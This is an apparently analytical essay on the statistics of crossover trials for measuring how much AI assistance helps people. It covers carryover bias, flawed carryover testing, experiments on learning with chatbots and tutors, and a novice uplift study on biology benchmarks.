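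Students took a short test before and after each lesson. The average score afterwards was 4.4 with the AI tutor and 3.6 with the class, and students gained about twice as much from the tutor. These figures imply an average of about 2.8 before the lessons. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports an advantage of 0.63 standard deviations for AI tutoring. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, a parallel trial needs about 79 people. A crossover needs only about 20 if the correlation between each person's two scores is 0.5.

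The trial compared AI tutoring with a taught class, whereas a typical uplift trial would compare it with students doing the same work without AI. In class, students solved problems together and a lecturer gave feedback. At home, they worked through the same activities with the AI tutor at their own pace, while someone supervised over Zoom. The trial therefore estimates the combined effect of these differences, and we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the AI and how much from, say, self-pacing. The tutor was also very different from an ordinary chatbot, because Kestin's team had supplied it with correct solutions and instructed it to reveal only one step at a time.

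This trial measured how much participants knew after a lesson, whereas most uplift trials measure how well people do a task while they have AI. A model could be very good at helping people with tasks but poor at teaching them, for example if it gives them answers that they use immediately and then forget.

### How the estimate works

The expected scores in a crossover fit in a two-by-two table, where μ is the average score in the first session without AI, τ is the effect of AI, and π is the period effect, meaning any change between sessions that affects everyone. The carryover from working with AI is λ_AI, and the carryover from working without it is λ_no. In the Harvard trial, "without AI" means the taught class.

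| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | μ + τ | μ + π + λ_AI |
| AI second | μ | μ + π + τ + λ_no |

To estimate the effect, we subtract each person's second score from their first and average these differences within each group. The expected averages are

AI first: τ − π − λ_AI

AI second: −τ − π − λ_no.

Both contain −π, so the period effect disappears when we subtract one average from the other. What remains is 2τ − λ_AI + λ_no. Halving it gives

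expected estimate = τ − (λ_AI − λ_no)/2.

Without carryover, the expected estimate is τ. In the earlier example, where the model is useless and practice adds half a point, both groups' average difference would be −0.5, so the estimated uplift would correctly be zero.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, illustrate the calculation with ten people who each receive two treatments. If one treatment is working with AI and the other is working without it, their average scores are:

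| Group | First session | Second session | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first (5 people) | 30.6 | 21.0 | 9.6 |
| AI second (5 people) | 22.2 | 30.0 | −7.8 |

The estimated uplift is (9.6 + 7.8)/2 = 8.7 points. If only AI affected the scores, the two differences would be the same size. Half the gap between them is (9.6 − 7.8)/2 = 0.9 points, so people seem to have done slightly worse in the second session, perhaps because they were tired.

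The standard error should also account for the period effect. Li and colleagues assume there is none, so they pool all ten people's differences between the treatments and get a standard error of 0.67. Measuring the spread within each group instead gives 0.63, because the gap between 9.6 and 7.8 no longer counts as noise. Ignoring the strata in stratified trials overstated the standard error in the same way.

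A team can lose much more precision by ignoring the pairing. Li and colleagues reviewed 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments and found that 72% presented their results as if different people had received each treatment. Only 23% reported a measure of the effect's precision that accounted for the pairing. Missed sessions also reduce precision, because a participant who misses one has no within-person difference.

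### When carryover biases the estimate

The bias depends only on the difference between the two carryovers, λ_AI − λ_no, which is called the differential carryover. If both conditions leave people half a point better off, everyone's second score rises by half a point, which cancels out like any other period effect.

Suppose the true uplift is one point:

| Carryover from AI | Carryover from no AI | Average estimate |
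|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, people keep everything they gained from AI. This might happen if a model gave them a laboratory protocol they could remember and reuse. The AI-first group would then do as well in the second session as the group using AI. The first session would show an uplift of one point and the second would show none, so the crossover estimate, which averages the two, would be half a point.

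In *Testing Times*, Senn (2020) expects carryover in drug trials usually to bias the estimate towards zero, because some of the better treatment's benefit lingers into the next period. In a trial of dangerous skills, this error would make a model look safer than it is. With AI, carryover could plausibly also exaggerate the uplift. People who work without AI in the first session may remember more than people who relied on a chatbot, and people who have just lost access to AI may put in less effort.

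Adding participants would not correct the error, and would make a false finding of uplift more likely. Suppose AI has no effect on scores in the session where it is used, but a first session without AI raises scores in the second session by half a point more than a first session with it. The estimate would be 0.25 points too high on average. If scores have a standard deviation of two points and a correlation of 0.6 between sessions, a trial of 100 people would show a significant uplift about 29% of the time, and a trial of 400 about 80% of the time.

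Balancing the order evens out equal carryover but not differential carryover, though researchers sometimes assume it is enough to remove both. *Impact of Two Resuscitation Sequences on Alveolar Ventilation during the First Minute*, a simulation trial of emergency care for children, reports that the researchers did not test for carryover because counterbalancing would have evened out any that remained. Their other precautions protected the trial better. Participants already knew the techniques, could practise on an identical manikin for as long as they liked, and then worked for only a minute under each condition, so they had little left to learn in the first session.

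### Using only the first session

Nothing can carry over into the first session, so comparing the two groups' first scores gives an unbiased estimate even if carryover is large. But this discards the within-person comparison and leaves an ordinary parallel trial, whose estimate has 2/(1 − ρ) times the variance of the crossover estimate.

| Correlation between sessions (ρ) | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | Share of uplift that carryover can hide before the first session alone has more power |
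|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 61% |

In the ten-person example, the first session alone gives an uplift of 30.6 − 22.2 = 8.4 points. This is close to the crossover estimate of 8.7, but the standard error rises from 0.63 to 1.14. For 100 people, with a standard deviation of two points and a correlation of 0.6, the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.5 points to 1.1.

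The last column comes from *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023). At a correlation of 0.5, a crossover is more likely than its first session alone to detect an effect unless carryover reduces the estimated effect by at least half. But power is the wrong measure for a government that needs to know how large the uplift is, because a precise estimate of half the true uplift could be worse than an imprecise but unbiased one.

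A fairer comparison includes both bias and random error. In the trial of 100 people, the estimate from the first session alone has a standard error of 0.40 points, compared with 0.18 for the crossover estimate. The crossover estimate has the smaller typical error (the root mean square) as long as differential carryover is below about 0.7 points. With 400 people, that limit falls to about 0.36 points, because a larger trial reduces random error but not bias. A crossover therefore improves accuracy most in small trials, where it also remains the better choice at higher levels of carryover.

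Adjusting for a pre-test makes the first-session estimate more precise, as in any parallel trial, but it adds little to the crossover estimate, because lasting differences in ability have already cancelled out. Teams should in any case report the first-session estimate separately, because carryover cannot have affected it. Only 19% of the trials in Li and colleagues' review did so. In the Harvard trial, students with the AI tutor learned more in both lessons, so carryover can't fully explain the tutor's advantage.

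### The rise and fall of testing for carryover

It seems sensible to check for carryover and use only the first session if there is any. Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, traces this two-stage procedure to a 1965 paper by the statistician James Grizzle. The test for carryover uses each person's total over both sessions. By the table of expected scores, the totals are

AI first: 2μ + π + τ + λ_AI

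AI second: 2μ + π + τ + λ_no.

The groups' average totals should differ only by the differential carryover, λ_AI − λ_no. If the difference is significant, the analyst discards the second session. Otherwise, the analyst uses the crossover estimate as if there were no carryover.

The procedure became standard. When Senn joined a pharmaceutical company in 1987, its programmers had already written software that ran the carryover test, chose the analysis and printed the P-value. In 1989, Peter Freeman showed that the procedure as a whole was misleading, for two reasons.

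The carryover test is weak because it compares different people. Adding up a person's two scores doubles the contribution of their ability, whereas subtracting one from the other removes it. The variance of the estimated differential carryover is

8σ²(1 + ρ)/N.

At a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the carryover estimate is four times that of the crossover estimate of uplift. Grizzle recognized that the carryover test lacked power and recommended a 10% significance level instead of 5%, but that does not help much. Even at that level, the trial of 100 people would detect a differential carryover of half a point only about 18% of the time. The test would have 80% power only if the differential carryover were about 1.8 points, which would bias the uplift estimate by 0.9 points, or five times that estimate's standard error.

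In the ten-person example, the average totals are 51.6 and 52.2, so the estimated differential carryover is only −0.6 points. This small estimate offers little reassurance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.0 to 3.8. The data are compatible with an uplift estimate that is 2.5 points too high or 1.9 points too low.

The other flaw is that the carryover test and the fallback analysis tend to go wrong together. They are linked by simple arithmetic:

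first-session estimate = crossover estimate + half the estimated differential carryover.

In the example, 8.4 = 8.7 − 0.3. Kabaila and Giri (2008), in *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, give the correlation between the first-session estimate and the carryover estimate as √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between sessions. When ρ is 0.6, this is 0.89.

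Unlucky randomization explains why the correlation is so high. If the AI-first group has more experts by chance, its totals will be higher and the test will appear to detect carryover. The analyst then uses only the first session, where the same surplus of experts makes AI look useful. That surplus would not have biased the crossover estimate, because each person's expertise cancels out. Senn says in reply to a reader that the test detects bad randomizations more than carryover, and that analysts who follow it then use the analysis that a bad randomization can bias.

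Senn simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients, with a correlation of 0.7 between sessions. The treatments were equally effective and there was no carryover, so every significant treatment effect was a false positive:

| Analysis | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Crossover estimate in every trial | 50 of 1,000 |
| First session in every trial | 53 of 1,000 |
| Two-stage procedure | 91 of 1,000 |
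| First session, in trials where the carryover test was significant | 48 of 99 |

Either analysis alone would have been fine. Using the carryover test to choose between them nearly doubled the false-positive rate, and when the test led to the fallback, almost half of the results were false positives. Without carryover, the overall rate cannot go much above 9.5%, the sum of 5% of the nine-tenths of trials that pass the test and the 5% of all trials in which the first session is significant by chance. Koner reports that the rate rose further in Freeman's simulations when there was differential carryover.

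Senn showed in 1996 that the error rate stays at 5% if the fallback to the first-session estimate uses a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. In the trial of 100 people, though, that estimate would then have to reach about 1.1 points to be significant, up from 0.8. Kabaila and Giri constructed a confidence interval that is shorter when the data show little sign of carryover and remains valid if there is some. At a correlation of 0.5, using this interval instead of the first session alone was equivalent to adding about 17% more participants when differential carryover was zero, and to losing 11% at worst. If a team knew there was no differential carryover, it could use the full crossover estimate, which is equivalent to having four times as many participants. Most of the design's precision therefore depends on knowledge about carryover that has to come from outside the trial.

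Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, complains that the two-stage procedure is still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. A milder version of the mistake is to treat a nonsignificant test result as proof that carryover is absent. *Comparison of three emergency department triage systems among Thai medical students* found no measurable carryover and took this as a sign that a week between sessions was long enough. That trial's three sessions allow a better test for carryover than two would, but the test may still have missed it.

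### Preventing carryover instead

Senn advises preventing carryover by design and using a crossover only when there is good reason to expect very little of it. In medicine, the main precaution is a washout, a gap between treatments that lets the first drug wear off. Knowledge may not wear off in the same way. Koner considers crossovers unsuitable for treatments that permanently change a patient's condition, such as surgery that cures a disease. A lesson that students remember is somewhat like such a treatment.

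The Harvard trial dealt with this by changing the topic. Students who learned about surface tension in the first week could not repeat their answers in a test on fluid flow. If both lessons had covered surface tension, what students learned in the first week would have raised their scores in the second, probably by more for those who had started with the better method. In an uplift trial, changing the task also stops people from reusing a plan that the AI wrote for them in the first session.

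The topics do not need to be equally difficult. Both groups moved from the first topic to the second at the same time, so a harder second topic would have lowered both groups' scores, and its effect would have cancelled out with the rest of the period effect.

It also doesn't matter if AI helps more with one topic than the other, provided the team wants to know the average effect. If the uplift is τ₁ in the first session and τ₂ in the second, and there is no carryover, the crossover estimates (τ₁ + τ₂)/2. But the groups' totals would then differ by τ₁ − τ₂, and differential carryover would also make them differ. A crossover has only four average scores, so it can estimate only four quantities. Three are the overall level, the effect of AI and the effect of period, which leaves one for everything else. The trial therefore can't distinguish differential carryover from AI helping more with one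 topic.

Changing the topic does not stop people from carrying over general skills. Students who had the AI tutor first may have learned how to break a problem into steps, which would help with any physics lesson. The class may have taught this too, perhaps more or less effectively. Some of the content may also have carried over, since surface tension and fluid flow are both about liquids. In a laboratory planning trial, someone who sees a model include controls and safety checks in one plan may include them in the next plan unprompted.

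Attitudes can also carry over. Shi and Ye discuss an HIV prevention trial in which participants used a monthly vaginal ring for six months and daily pills for another six, in random order. People who were used to the ring, which needs no daily effort, might find the pills especially burdensome and take fewer of them. A washout would do little to prevent this. Similarly, students who had just spent a lesson with a patient personal tutor could find the next week's class frustrating and learn less from it, which would make the tutor look better than it was.

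Testing students before each lesson, as the Harvard team did, only partly solves these problems. Subtracting the second week's pre-test score from its post-test score removes any effect of the first week that raises both scores equally, but not one that changes how much the student learns during the second lesson. The second week's pre-test also comes after the first condition, so it is not a true baseline, and adjusting for it can introduce bias. Senn concludes in *The AB/BA crossover* that baseline measurements do not solve the problem of carryover and that any analysis will depend on assumptions about it.

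Some trials add two more groups, one that works with AI in both sessions and one that never does. This lets researchers estimate carryover from changes within each person. But people in the extra groups never switch, so researchers can't directly compare each person's work with and without AI. The simplest analysis also assumes that carryover from AI is the same whether people keep or lose the model, which is unlikely if losing it is what discourages them.

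Changing the topic also reduces precision. People differ in which topics they know, so their scores on two topics usually correlate less than their scores on two versions of the same task. If the correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the variance of the crossover estimate rises by two-thirds. That increase is usually worth accepting to avoid a bias of unknown size.

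## What people keep after working with AI: experiments on learning

The estimate from a crossover trial is biased by half the differential carryover, so a team planning one needs to know how much people keep from a session with AI and how much from a session without it. In several experiments that come close to measuring this, researchers let randomly chosen participants practise with AI, then tested everyone without it. In most of them, people who had used AI did worse than the control group, but in one of the more careful trials they did better. A crossover trial could therefore overstate or understate uplift, depending on the task and on how people use the model.

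### Better practice and worse exams in high-school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam with similar ones.

The conditions differed only during practice. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes, some also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version of it. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The estimates in the table come from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the earlier version of Bastani, Bastani and colleagues' paper, and adjust for students' previous grades.

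| Condition during practice | Practice score | Exam score | Exam difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% | |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% | −0.19 standard deviations |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% | −0.01 standard deviations |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The 95% confidence interval for the exam difference runs from about −0.35 to −0.04 standard deviations. Students with the tutoring version had far higher practice scores than the control group and about the same exam scores.

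The chatbot's mistakes do not seem to be the main reason for the loss. It answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, mostly because of errors in logic, but these errors lowered scores much more on the practice problems than on the matching exam problems. The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a crutch.

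Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. A team running a crossover therefore cannot rely on participants to report whether the first session affected them.

### Programmers and online volunteers who lost their AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a larger loss among programmers. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, 52 mostly junior software engineers had 35 minutes to write code with a Python library that was new to them. One group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

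With so few participants, the size of the gap is very uncertain. If the groups were equally large, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors while coding, and the researchers suspect that fixing those errors helped people learn.

Engineer's Codex, a programming newsletter, objects that the quiz left out code writing and so favoured the skills that the control group had practised. In a crossover, the second session would be another coding task, so the carryover could be smaller than the gap on the quiz.

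In three online experiments, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had participants work on fractions or reading comprehension with or without GPT-5. Partway through the session, they removed the model without warning and gave everyone three more problems. A crossover trial similarly takes AI away from participants who start with it.

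| Experiment | Solved, AI arm | Solved, control arm | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped, AI arm | Skipped, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI arm could pass this check by copying the model's answers. This left 97% of the AI arm but only 74% of the control arm, which had probably lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers used an unaided pre-test for exclusions and lost similar shares of both arms. The gap was less than half as large.

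Skipped problems are a separate measure of motivation, because participants knew there was no penalty for a wrong answer. In the reading experiment, AI users had a skip rate seven percentage points higher and a solve rate 13 points lower, so skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in solve rate. The rest comes from wrong answers. Payment did not depend on performance, so the loss of motivation might be smaller in an uplift trial that pays for good results.

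### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found, by contrast, that access to AI improved learning. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. About half could use AI, and roughly two-thirds of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had not had access answered 56.3% of questions correctly. Those who had scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later.

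Students with AI access broke the test rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating could account for up to about a third of the immediate gain.

One explanation for the remaining gain is that students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information, though both groups worked for about the same amount of time. Contractor and Reyes point out that students outside a laboratory might instead use AI to finish sooner, and then learn less.

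They also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized trials that tested students without AI after they had used it for a period. The average effect, including their own estimates, was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The other trials' estimates ranged from −0.19, for Bastani and colleagues' plain chatbot, to 0.86, for engineering students who had a structured guide to prompting. The comparison covers only students. Including the programmers and the online volunteers, who all did worse after using AI, would lower the average.

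In several of these trials, people who asked AI for explanations did better afterwards than people who asked it for answers. In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, participants who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% for those who wanted hints or clarification. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using AI, three with average quiz scores below 40% and three with averages of 65% or more, though each group had only two to seven people. These comparisons are not randomized, and people who ask for explanations may already be keener to learn. Bastani and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence because the researchers chose which classes got the version that withheld answers, although the two versions also differed in accuracy.

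### What these results would do to a crossover

The table treats each difference on the unaided test as the differential carryover, λ_AI − λ_no, and halves it to get the error in the crossover estimate. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Differential carryover | Error in the crossover estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | −0.74 | 0.37 too high |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | −0.42 | 0.21 too high |
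| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | −0.20 | 0.10 too high |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | −0.19 | 0.10 too high |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutoring version | −0.01 | About zero |
| Contractor and Reyes, knowledge test | +0.27 | 0.14 too low |

The crossover with 100 people in the earlier example had a standard error of 0.09 standard deviations. The smaller errors in the table are about that large, and the largest is about four times as large. The first session alone would be more accurate for results above about 0.36 standard deviations, and two of the six results are above that limit.

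The results for Bastani and colleagues' plain chatbot show how a crossover could overstate uplift. Suppose students who start without the chatbot score 28.4, then 42.1 once they have it, a gain of 13.7 points. Students who start with it also score 42.1, but after losing it they score 23.0, which is 5.4 points lower than if they had never had it. Their scores therefore drop by 19.1 points. Leaving aside any period effect, the crossover estimate is the average of the two changes, 16.4 points, which is 20% higher than the 13.7 points the chatbot actually added.

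Contractor and Reyes' essay results illustrate the opposite error. Students with AI access wrote essays that scored 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale. A week later, all the students wrote another essay on the same topic without AI, and those who had had access the first time scored 0.31 points higher. With those figures, a crossover would give an average estimate of 0.25 − 0.31/2, or about 0.1 points, which underestimates the uplift by about 60%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the example shows how the error would arise but doesn't establish its size.

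These calculations assume that practice without AI helps people equally whether they then work with AI or continue without it. In a crossover, people who start without AI use it in the second session, so their carryover, λ_no, is the effect of unaided practice on aided work. None of the experiments measured this effect, because their control groups never went on to use AI.

The assumption can change the direction of the error. Suppose practice without AI raises later unaided scores by 0.30 standard deviations and practice with a chatbot raises them by 0.11, which gives the gap of −0.19 in the table. If people using a chatbot benefit only a third as much from earlier practice without AI as people working unaided do, λ_no is 0.10 and the differential carryover is +0.01, so the bias almost disappears. If they do not benefit at all, it is +0.11 and the crossover understates the uplift. An AI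 agent that did the whole task could make both carryovers close to zero, because its user would learn little and would not need to know much.

All these experiments measured learning in classrooms, coding tasks or short online sessions. None involved planning laboratory work for a biological weapon or breaking into a network, and the participants had little in common with a determined attacker. The models they used are also out of date. A more capable model might explain things better but might also give people less reason to think for themselves. For a crossover that stays on one topic, it is reasonable to check how the conclusion would change if the differential carryover were 0.4 standard deviations in either direction.

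### Which kinds of carryover a new task removes

The tests in these experiments mostly covered what people had just worked on. An uplift trial can reduce carryover by changing the task between sessions, as the Harvard tutoring trial did, but this removes only some kinds of carryover.

| What persists from the first session | Likely error in the crossover estimate | Does a new task remove it? |
|---|---|---|
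| Facts about the topic | Too low if people learned more with AI, too high if they learned less | Mostly, if the topics are unrelated |
| A method or plan copied from AI | Too low | Only if the new task needs a different method |
| Familiarity with the task format | None if both groups gain it equally | No |
| Skill at prompting | None in a two-session crossover | No |
| Lower motivation after losing AI | Too high | No |

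Of the things people learn while working with AI, facts are the easiest for a trial to deal with. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested an AI mathematics tutor with a delayed test and found only marginally significant gains, mainly on material that students had practised. Changing the topic would remove most of such a benefit. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people worked on a business problem and then answered follow-up questions about it without AI. Earlier access to AI did them no detectable harm, and participants with less education did modestly better. The researchers call this "carry over" rather than learning, because nobody had to apply the same skills to a new task.

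Carryover from a copied method is harder to remove, because people can reuse the outline of one laboratory plan for a different project. Choosing a task that needs a different method would help, but would reduce precision somewhat.

Familiarity with the format usually cancels out because both groups gain it. It might not if AI fills in the answer form or operates the software for people in the first session. They would then have to learn to use the form or software in the second session, while the other group would already know how. Giving everyone an unscored practice task without AI before the trial would reduce this difference.

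Prompting skill gained in the first session of a simple crossover cannot affect the second. People who start with AI get better at using it but then lose access, and people who start without it have had no chance to improve. The skill can matter in designs that give people AI again after taking it away.

Giving people a new task may not restore their motivation after they lose AI. Liu and colleagues' participants got new problems at that point and still skipped more of them than the control group did. The researchers suggest that quick answers from AI make unaided work feel harder by comparison. This would lower unaided scores on any second task, related or not, so a crossover would overstate the uplift. A team could record skipped questions and time spent on the task to see whether people who have lost AI are giving up.

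### Why a washout works better for images than for procedures

Giving people the same task twice is easier to justify in radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how professional radiologists use AI predictions. In this kind of experiment, a radiologist can read the same image with and without AI, with a washout of several weeks between readings. Comparing the two readings cancels out differences in difficulty between images and differences in ability between radiologists.

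The washout is essential because memory could hide the effect of AI completely. If radiologists remembered every image and repeated their first answer, each would perform equally well with and without AI, however useful the AI was. Comparing only the first reading of each image would still show the benefit, but less precisely. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average. They attribute this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of what they already knew.

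Radiologists could plausibly forget one image within weeks, since they see so many similar ones. After years of training, they are also unlikely to read the next image much better for having seen a few more. But a novice who spends a session learning how a laboratory procedure works may forget an exact quantity and still remember which steps are necessary and why, which would help in a second attempt at the same task.

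Contractor and Reyes' trial suggests that a week is too short for most of what students learn to fade. Control students answered about 31% of questions correctly before studying, 56% right after and 50% a week later. If the tests were equally hard, they kept about three-quarters of their gain.

The advantage of having had AI also lasted. It fell from 6.7 to 5.1 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. It did not fall when measured in standard deviations, because scores on the second test were less spread out. Even if the advantage shrank by a quarter every week, it would take more than eight weeks to fall below a tenth of its original size. Forgetting usually slows down over time, so it could take longer.

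Differential carryover may not shrink with time. In a trial of 69 young novice programmers that Contractor and Reyes include in their comparison, those who had practised with AI did about as well as the others on an immediate test. A week later they were 0.41 standard deviations ahead on a different test, which involved modifying code, though the difference was only marginally significant. The effect of a gap also depends on what people do during it. In a long washout, participants might read about the task or practise it with AI at home. Contractor and Reyes did not tell their students in advance that there would be a second test, and only 5% looked up more about their topic in the meantime.

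Evidence about longer use of AI is scarce. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a month-long study in which conversations with AI helped people judge claims at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so something other than AI might have caused the decline, which is also the weakness of Meta's fixed order.

A short gap can still be useful if people are tired or frustrated after losing AI. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately, so nobody knows whether the drop in effort would have lasted until the next day. In a crossover uplift trial, it makes sense to change the topic between sessions to limit carryover of facts, and to leave at least a day between them so people can recover. Recruiting people who already know the general methods would reduce carryover further because they have less left to learn,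 just as experienced radiologists learn little from one more image, but a team studying what AI does for novices can't do this.

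## Alternating AI access from question to question: ten novices on biology benchmarks

A crossover trial switches each participant once. A team with many short tasks can instead switch people back and forth for weeks and collect dozens of answers from each. Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI models, and SecureBio did this with ten novices and about 200 biology questions. AI raised their scores a great deal. But we can learn much less about novices in general from several hundred answers by ten people than from the same number by a hundred people, and two months of practice may have changed what the study measured.

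### What the study did

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, ten people answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. In the second, 47 people with science or technology backgrounds did longer coding tasks. Each person typically did one task, either with or without AI, so this was a parallel trial.

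Without AI, participants could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. With AI, they could also use leading models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had 1.5 to 6 hours for each question.

The ten novices' questions came from six sets. Multiplying the number of questions by the number of people assigned to each one gives the number of answers:

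| Question set | Questions | People per question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 2 | 56 |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 206 | | 394 |

Each novice probably answered about 39 questions, assuming that "people per question" counts both conditions together. The paper does not specify this, and the total would be 788 if the phrase meant people in each condition. The coding tasks suggest that it covers both. Four tasks with 15 people each make 60 places for 47 people. Counting each condition separately would make 120 places, or about two and a half tasks per person, but people typically did one.

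### What an odds ratio of 4.16 means

Overall, the odds ratio for a correct answer with AI was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting lab work with viruses, the average score was 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, it was 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it.

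Experts without AI scored 22.2% and 31.0% on these two tests, lower than the novices with AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. AI alone often scored higher than novices using it, for example 49% compared with 25% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test.

The abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, which is not what an odds ratio of 4.16 means. An accuracy of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, which is 3.6 times as high. The same odds ratio implies a smaller ratio of accuracies when people already do well without AI:

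| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

Someone who is right half the time could not possibly become 4.16 times as accurate.

The 5% and 17% are also unlikely to be simple averages. On five of the six question sets, the average score with AI was between 25% and 42%. Even if everyone had scored zero on World Class Biology, the average over all the answers with AI would have been about 29%. A likely explanation is that 5% and 17% are predictions for an average person on a question of typical difficulty. Easy questions raise the average score above the score on a typical question, as in this made-up example with an odds ratio of 4.16 throughout:

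| Question | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.5% | 2% |
| Typical | 5% | 18% |
| Easy | 34% | 69% |
| Average of the three | 13% | 30% |

Here AI makes people 3.6 times as accurate on a typical question but only 2.2 times as accurate on average. A government that wants to know how many more questions novices can answer with AI needs the averages.

The coding trial was much less precise. With 15 people split between two arms, a single task has a minimum detectable effect of about 1.4 standard deviations. On one task, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it. On a long virology task, people without AI scored slightly higher (0.58) than people with AI (0.53). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key research paper at the start, which left less for AI to find.

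### Separating people from questions

In OpenAI's biology trial, everyone did the same five tasks, so a hard task lowered scores in both arms. Here only one or two people answered each question, so the harder questions could by chance fall mostly in one condition. If alternation assigned conditions like coin tosses, half of the questions with two answers would have one from each condition, a quarter would have two with AI, and a quarter would have two without. With 40 such questions, if the chance of a correct answer varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, chance differences in difficulty would typically shift the estimated uplift by about 4.5 points.

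A model can correct for this by giving each person and each question a separate term:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + τ × AI + person + question,

where p is the probability that a particular person answers a particular question correctly. The person term is higher for people who do well in general, and the question term is higher for easier questions. The model estimates τ, the logarithm of the odds ratio, from what remains.

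The model has too few answers per question to estimate each question's difficulty freely. Humanity's Last Exam had one answer per question, so a wrong answer alone could mean either that the question was hard or that the person lacked AI. Having two answers per question helps only a little. If one person answered each virology question with AI and another answered it without, at most about 18 of the 60 questions would have one right answer and one wrong one. When both people are wrong, the pair provides no direct evidence about AI's effect.

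The usual solution is to treat the question terms as random effects, meaning draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose spread the model estimates. The model then treats a question that two people got wrong as probably hard, but not impossible. The drawback is that the estimate depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

Random effects also matter for generalizing to other questions. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that researchers who want to generalize this way should treat their questions as a sample, because they could have chosen different ones. Suppose people answer 20 questions with a useless AI and 20 different questions without it, and the first 20 happen to be easier. If the analysis ignores differences between questions, the gap in scores will look like uplift, and recruiting more people will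 only make that false result look more certain. The false-positive rate can approach 100%.

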